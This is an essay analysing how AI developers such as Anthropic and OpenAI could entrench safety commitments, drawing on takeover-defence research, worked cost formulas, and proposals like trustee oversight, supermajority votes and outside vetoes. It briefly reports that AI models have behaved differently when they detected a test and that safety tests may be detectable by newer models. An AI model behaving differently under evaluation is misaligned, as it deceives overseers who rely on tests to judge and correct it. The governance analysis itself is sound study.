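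Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that Anthropic expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees act mainly by advising and by electing and removing directors, and both depend on what they learn about the company. Gadinis considers this dependence the weakest part of Anthropic's arrangements. Anthropic warns that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test and that its monitoring does not cover every use of them. It also warns that it may lose visibility into its processes as Claude writes most of its code. If managers don't know about a failure, or decide not to report it, the trustees can't replace a director for allowing it.

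## Which arguments carry over to safety commitments

Nobody has measured what happens when a company entrenches a safety commitment. Researchers studied takeover defences to answer a different question, but some scholars have begun to apply their work to AI developers, with Fried and Reiter going furthest. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, a discussion with Frazier (2026), Tallarita also drew on research into stakeholders and unequal voting rights to consider what would make a safety commitment last. An argument about takeover defences carries over only if its premise also holds for a safety commitment. The verdicts in the table are mostly inferences because there is so little direct evidence.

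| Argument about takeover defences | Premise | Does it hold for a safety commitment? |
|---|---|---|
| Boards entrench themselves out of self-interest | The board gains from the protection | Seldom when the board makes the promise, often when it drops it |
| Protection lowers company value | Share value captures most costs and benefits | No, if outsiders bear much of the harm |
| Protected directors answer to nobody | Shareholders are a good check on the board | Only partly, and a replacement is hard to find |
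| Defences make promises believable | People who rely on the promise can withhold something | Not for the public, partly for staff, customers and governments |
| Protection outlasts its purpose | Circumstances change while the protection stays | Yes, and probably faster in AI |
| Competition limits what protected managers can waste | Rivals push the company towards better decisions | Often not, because rivals may profit from taking the risk |

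### Who gains from the promise

Economists distrust a board that refuses a takeover bid, since refusing lets its members keep their jobs. A safety commitment usually doesn't protect their jobs. Suppose delaying risky models costs shareholders $2 billion. A chief executive who owns 2 per cent of the shares would lose $40 million and be no safer from dismissal.

The chief executive is tempted to drop the promise later, when doing so could recover that $40 million. The public therefore has most reason to be suspicious when a board abandons a safety commitment, unlike shareholders, whose suspicion is most justified when a board adopts a takeover defence.

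Some promises don't constrain a company because they forbid only what it never planned to do. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. Google included its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the motto was not legally binding, and critics accuse the company of abandoning it.

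The concern about directors' self-interest also applies to a safety commitment if it protects their jobs. Ortutay reports an example from Gadinis about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to run a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duty to shareholders because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. The public benefit corporation is meant to let directors refuse such an offer. But if an AI developer's board refused one because it distrusted the buyer with its models, the directors would also keep their seats, and outsiders couldn't tell whether distrust or self-interest had mattered more. A clause that let only the current directors certify a model as safe would raise the same doubt about their motives.

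A company may also profit from a safety rule that hinders its rivals. If a developer with revenue of $50 billion already spends $1 billion a year on testing, a law requiring every developer to spend that much would cost it nothing extra, but would take half the revenue of a rival with $2 billion. This is a reason to examine what developers ask legislators for, but it doesn't count against a promise that binds only the company making it.

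### Harm that share prices leave out

Suppose the promise that costs the $100 billion company's shareholders $2 billion also spares outsiders $10 billion in expected harm. Society gains $8 billion overall, but a study of share prices would record only an abnormal return of minus 2 per cent. If the company's assets have a book value of $50 billion, its q would fall from 2.00 to 1.96.

Making companies pay for the harm they cause would close only part of this gap. Suppose the $10 billion represents a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The company can't pay out more than it is worth, so avoiding the disaster would save its shareholders only about $1 billion in expected liability, and the promise would still look like a loss of about 1 per cent.

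Companies often pay less than they could. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025), Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, rejects the theory that shareholders profit only after a company has satisfied everyone with a legitimate claim on it. He lists tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded petrol among the harmful products companies have sold for profit, and says investors often recover more than they invested from companies that never compensate society.

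Chung, Lin and Yang noted that researchers had paid much less attention to how entrenched managers affect different stakeholders than to other questions about governance and stakeholders. Some of the most useful evidence about effects on outsiders comes from banks, because taxpayers may have to rescue them. For *Management insulation and bank failures* (2021), Ferreira, Kershaw and colleagues collected the charters and bylaws of 276 American bank holding companies and scored each company from 1 to 6 by how long a majority of shareholders would need to take control of the board. Shareholders could do so almost immediately at the lowest scores and would need about two years at the highest.

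Unlike the entrenchment index, this measure accounts for how rules combine. A staggered board gives directors little protection if shareholders can dismiss them without a reason, or can add enough seats to outvote them. By the most conservative estimate, banks with the highest scores in 2003 were 18 percentage points less likely to receive a government bailout in 2008 and 2009 than banks with the lowest. But the scores did not predict q, return on assets or share returns, and the entrenchment index did not reliably predict bailouts. A study using the standard index and measures of value would therefore have missed the connection.

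Ferreira and colleagues claim only a correlation. Banks with protected managers received fewer bailouts partly because they turned the money down, but they were also in a stronger financial position. This may be because protected managers took fewer risks, which would fit the "quiet life" that Bertrand and Mullainathan described. Even so, the same may not apply to AI developers. A bank manager who wants to avoid trouble can lend less, but at a company racing its competitors, releasing the next model may be easier than explaining a delay. Bank regulators also limited the risks that all of these managers could take.

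### Who takes the shareholders' place

Economists want directors to answer to shareholders because shareholders lose money when directors make bad decisions. If a developer neglects safety, its shareholders may gain while others are harmed. Whether the shareholders gain overall depends partly on what else they own.

Battocletti, Enriques and Romano (2023) argue that diversified shareholders have a reason to restrain a company large enough to damage the whole economy, because the damage would reduce the value of their other investments. Suppose an index fund owns 5 per cent of the developer and 5 per cent of every other listed company, and the safety commitment costs the fund $100 million. If $4 billion of the harm the commitment prevents would have fallen on other listed companies, the fund saves $200 million and should support the commitment. If only $1 billion would have fallen on them,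 the fund saves $50 million and should oppose it, even though outsiders still gain $10 billion in total.

Battocletti and colleagues therefore want to limit dual-class shares at systemically important companies, where a founder could otherwise ignore these investors. *Controlling Externalities* (2021) points out a possible advantage of dual-class shares. A founder who sells shares but keeps control can invest the money in other companies, which gives the founder a reason not to harm them. On this view, a founder's shrinking stake might benefit everyone else, even though it worries fellow shareholders. But this reasoning doesn't apply well to Anthropic's founders, because giving shares away doesn't give them a stake in other companies.

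Shill (2023), in *The Social Costs (and Benefits) of Dual-Class Stock*, says the debate over founder control had focused on investors and overlooked costs to society. The limited evidence is unfavourable to founders. Forst, Chavez and colleagues (2021), in *Excess insider control and corporate social responsibility*, found that dual-class companies performed worse on social responsibility the further insiders' voting power exceeded their economic stake. The link was mainly with how the companies treated employees and communities.

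Shareholders sometimes protect people outside the company. *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, 2019) found that companies targeted by environmental activist investors reduced their toxic releases and greenhouse gas emissions, and that air quality improved within a mile of their plants. The companies spent more on pollution controls rather than simply producing less. Shielding a board from all shareholders would also shield it from investors like these.

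Trustees could take the shareholders' place, but then somebody has to check the trustees. If a large majority of investors can dismiss the trustees, Fried and Reiter expect investors not to use this power when humanity is really at risk, or at least to fear public criticism and government intervention if they did. This is reassuring only if investors recognise the danger. Trustees are most useful when investors think a risk is exaggerated, but that is also when investors would consider it reasonable to dismiss them. At OpenAI, holders of two thirds of the shares outside the Foundation can remove up to a third of the directors in a year, but the Foundation can choose the replacements.

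Strine would rely on outside law rather than developers' self-restraint. Companies would initially have to pay for harm from their AI even without proof of carelessness, until they had reliable ways to show they had taken proper care. Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose public ownership in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, arguing that market incentives have already led both companies to put investors before the public. Nationalisation would remove private shareholders' pressure for profit, but the public would then depend on elected officials to resist other pressures, such as the wish to stay ahead of a foreign rival.

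*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* objects to a company settling such questions by itself. It criticizes Anthropic's constitution, which describes the values Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. The article argues that the more thorough a company's own rules are, the more they seem to resolve questions that should remain open to public debate. Entrenching a safety commitment could make this problem worse if legislators treated the commitment as a substitute for law. But a charter can't stop a legislature from imposing stricter rules, so even when a company promises to do more than the law requires, the public can still demand more.

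### Who can withhold something

The supplier in the earlier example could refuse to buy special equipment until the manufacturer made its promise believable. The people a dangerous model might harm have no such investment in the developer to withhold, so the company loses nothing from them directly when it breaks a promise.

Employees do have something to withhold: their willingness to work for less, or to stay at all. Suppose 200 researchers each accept $300,000 a year less than a rival would pay because they trust the company's safety commitments. The company saves $60 million a year, which it would lose by breaking its word. If keeping the promise costs $2 billion, that saving is far too small to make the company keep it. A mass departure would cost much more, as OpenAI's board learned in 2023, but the employees were then defending the chief executive. Fried and Reiter note that the researchers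 who seemed most concerned about safety eventually left to start ventures that could compete with OpenAI. Their departure may have punished OpenAI, but it also removed the people most likely to object to a later broken promise.

Customers' influence on safety depends on the company's business model. Gadinis says Anthropic sells trust and predictability to its biggest clients, which include banks, insurers and drugmakers. xAI relies heavily on advertising, so it gains when a less constrained chatbot keeps people talking to it. But even business customers mostly punish failures that affect them. A bank will leave a developer whose model leaks account details, but it has much less reason to leave one that is training a dangerous new model, and may want to use that model as soon as possible.

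Governments can withhold contracts and approvals. OpenAI's agreement with the two attorneys general who reviewed its restructuring is the nearest thing to bonding with the public. Like the supplier, the attorneys general had the most influence before they gave the company what it wanted.

### Rule or discretion

Even a promise that benefits outsiders can go out of date. A safety policy might require a test that newer models can detect, or forbid something that better safeguards have since made harmless. The board needs the power to change the policy to fix such problems, but it could also use that power to drop a safeguard that people still need.

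We can compare these two mistakes in a simple formula. It is an inference from the debate over precommitment, not an established result. Let p be the chance that an unbound board would wrongly drop a good safeguard, and L the cost if it did. Let r be the chance that the rule is outdated, and M the cost of keeping an outdated rule. If a bound board never drops the safeguard and an unbound one always replaces an outdated rule, discretion has an expected cost of p × L and binding has an expected cost of r × M. The company should therefore bind itself if:

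p × L > r × M

Suppose p is 0.3, L is $10 billion, r is 0.2 and M is $8 billion. Discretion then has an expected cost of $3 billion and binding has an expected cost of $1.6 billion, so the company should bind itself. If r rises to 0.5, the expected cost of binding rises to $4 billion and the company should keep its discretion. The two expected costs are equal when r is 0.375.

The answer also depends on whose costs the company counts. If its shareholders would bear only a tenth of L, the board may expect them to lose $0.3 billion if the company keeps its discretion and $1.6 billion if it binds itself. It will then refuse a commitment that would benefit society as a whole. This is a reason to expect companies to bind themselves too seldom when they decide alone.

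M should include the harm from whatever people do to avoid triggering the rule. According to *the trust*, an anonymous blog post, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic was concerned that the company's old commitment to pause had put pressure on teams to play down their findings about what its models could do. This is second-hand evidence from a weak source, but the mechanism is plausible. If one test result can stop a project worth billions, everyone whose work depends on the project has a reason to want a lower score. A strict rule can then leave a board less informed than a flexible one would.

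Nobody can measure p or r precisely, and the people with the best information work for the company. An executive who wants to drop a rule has a reason to call it outdated, and a trustee who wants to keep it has a reason to distrust the executive. The formula is more useful for identifying what two people disagree about than for settling the question. For example, they might agree that a mistaken release would do far more harm than a needless delay, but disagree about how likely the board is to make either mistake.

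### When rivals make no promise

Giroud and Mueller found that competition limits the damage protected managers do to a company's performance. Competition doesn't limit the damage to outsiders in the same way, because a rival can undercut a careful company by taking more risk. Strine compares this to a badly refereed football match, in which even the cleanest players commit fouls to survive.

Fried and Reiter expect companies without mission guardians to take up the profitable projects that guarded companies abandon. Engineers may take a cancelled project to another employer or start a company to develop it. Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians at one or two companies would bring little social benefit unless the rest of the industry had them too. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in a filing that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed in using AI to build better AI. A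 company that believes this will expect to lose a great deal by stopping that work.

If there is a chance c that a rival would cause the same harm anyway, keeping the safeguard prevents only (1 − c) × L. With the original figures, binding is worthwhile only if 3 × (1 − c) is greater than 1.6, so c must be below about 47 per cent. Losing ground to a less careful rival could also increase M.

However, c differs between promises. Suppose two developers each run an independent 1 per cent risk of losing control of a model. If one eliminates its risk, the combined risk falls from almost 2 per cent to 1 per cent, even if the other changes nothing. But if both are about to release a tool that makes it easier to design a dangerous virus, one developer's refusal achieves little unless the other also refuses. Competition is therefore a weaker objection to entrenching promises about a company's own security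 than to entrenching a promise to withhold something its rivals will release.

A company could promise to pause only if certain rivals also paused. This would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of pausing, but each company might then wait for another to go first. Someone would also have to check that they had all paused.

### Promises that expire

Evidence on sunsets for founders' extra votes suggests a similar term for safety commitments. If a rule has a 10 per cent chance of going out of date each year, the chance that it is out of date (r) is about 0.34 after four years and 0.41 after five. On the original figures, binding the company stops being worthwhile during the fifth year. If the yearly chance is 20 per cent, which may be more realistic for AI, binding stops being worthwhile during the third.

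An expiry date has a drawback for safety commitments that it doesn't have for founders' shares. When a founder's extra votes expire, power passes to the shareholders whom the arrangement disadvantaged, whereas the expiry of a safety commitment frees the company it restricted and ends the public's protection. The board can drop the commitment by not renewing it, and could also delay a risky project until the commitment lapses.

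A review date would be safer than an expiry date, with the old promise staying in force until the company adopts a replacement that the reviewers accept. But if the reviewers and the company can't agree, an outdated promise will stay in force, which is what the expiry date was supposed to prevent.

The supermajority needed to override Anthropic's trustees instead rose over time, which made the protection stronger. Writing on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the trust's designers gave two reasons for the increase: the company's accumulating experience and the greater need for commitment as its technology became more powerful. The second reason fits the formula, because more powerful technology increases L. If r rises from 0.2 to 0.5 but L doubles to $20 billion, discretion has an expected cost of $6 billion and binding $4 billion, so the company should still bind itself.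 Takeover defences seem to become less useful as a company ages, but a safety commitment may become more useful, even as its wording becomes more likely to need revision.

### Making promises easier to tighten than to loosen

Because a board usually gains from loosening a safety commitment but not from tightening it, a company could require more votes to loosen one than to tighten it. Suppose a board has seven directors, four of whom a trust elected, as at Anthropic. Under simple majority rule, the other three directors need to persuade only one of the trust's four to loosen the commitment. If loosening requires six votes, they need to persuade at least three. Four votes could still be enough to tighten the commitment in an emergency.

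The voting rule would itself need protection, or a simple majority could repeal it and then loosen the policy. Any two directors could also block a sensible change.

It may also be hard to say which changes count as loosening. Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with risk reports and a roadmap. A board could describe such a change as an improvement, and somebody would have to decide whether the stricter vote applied. Treating the removal of any safeguard as loosening would avoid that dispute, but the company would then need six votes to replace a bad test with a better one.

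Directors may also hesitate to adopt a restriction they can't easily undo. A company could let them introduce new restrictions for a year at a time and make only the confirmed ones hard to remove. But boards might then keep every burdensome restriction temporary.

### Consent from outside

A company could also let an outside body veto any weakening of the promise. Suppose this body blocks 80 per cent of bad changes and 30 per cent of good ones. When r is 0.5, its veto prevents 80 per cent of a $3 billion expected loss, or $2.4 billion, but causes 30 per cent of a $4 billion loss, or $1.2 billion. The veto is therefore worth a net $1.2 billion, even though binding the board completely would do more harm than good.

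The benefit depends on whether the body can tell good changes from bad ones. If it refuses 30 per cent of both, it prevents a loss of $0.9 billion but causes one of $1.2 billion. An outside body that gets all its information from the company may do no better.

An enforcer also needs the will to refuse when a company asks to be released from its commitments. Fried and Reiter suspect that the attorneys general who oversee OpenAI's commitments may lack the will, the means or the political influence to enforce them effectively. Gioino reports that Fried thinks OpenAI might ask them to modify the 2025 agreement. An attorney general who agreed would legally release the company from its promise, whether or not the reason was good.

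Government bodies may also want a commitment weakened. Gadinis notes that Anthropic clashed with the federal government to preserve a policy against using its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. If Anthropic had needed that government's consent to change the policy, the requirement would have offered no protection, because the government itself wanted the change. A company could require consent from two bodies with different interests, such as a state regulator and a trust, but sensible changes would then also need approval from both.

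### Published reasons

A duty to publish reasons before weakening a promise leaves the final decision to the board, so it does relatively little harm when the promise is out of date. It also gives other people time to respond. If the company had to announce the change 90 days in advance, researchers could threaten to leave, customers could ask for assurances, and legislators could hold hearings.

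Companies already publish a lot about risk, but mostly for investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, finds that Anthropic's prospectus covers harms to society only where they might become a cost to the company. Delaware requires public benefit corporations to report periodically on how they have served the people they affect, but Anthropic's disclosures describe effort rather than results. Chakravorti proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" that would have to disclose, among other things, who checks the AI and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. If a company weakened a safety policy, outsiders could then compare the company's reasons with evidence of how well the old policy had worked.

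Published reasons are useful only if the facts behind them are true. Gadinis cites scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022 in which insiders knew about a failure well before outsiders did. Even the board may not know about a failure. Strine recalls that Enron's protection against a fall in its own share price was funded almost entirely with its own shares, so it would fail when Enron needed it. Most of the directors were respectable, but they apparently never asked for an explanation. Strine recommends a board committee for the main risks of a company's own industry, because audit committees are too busy with financial risks. Outside evaluators who work inside the company could check what managers tell such a committee. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as accepting evaluators of this kind without waiting for the rest of the industry.

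Publication can also make a company less candid. Anthropic warns investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", and that risk gives its lawyers a reason to keep the statements vague. Publishing reasons also doesn't give anyone a veto. For example, Anthropic's public explanation of why it was dropping its commitment to pause did not stop the change.
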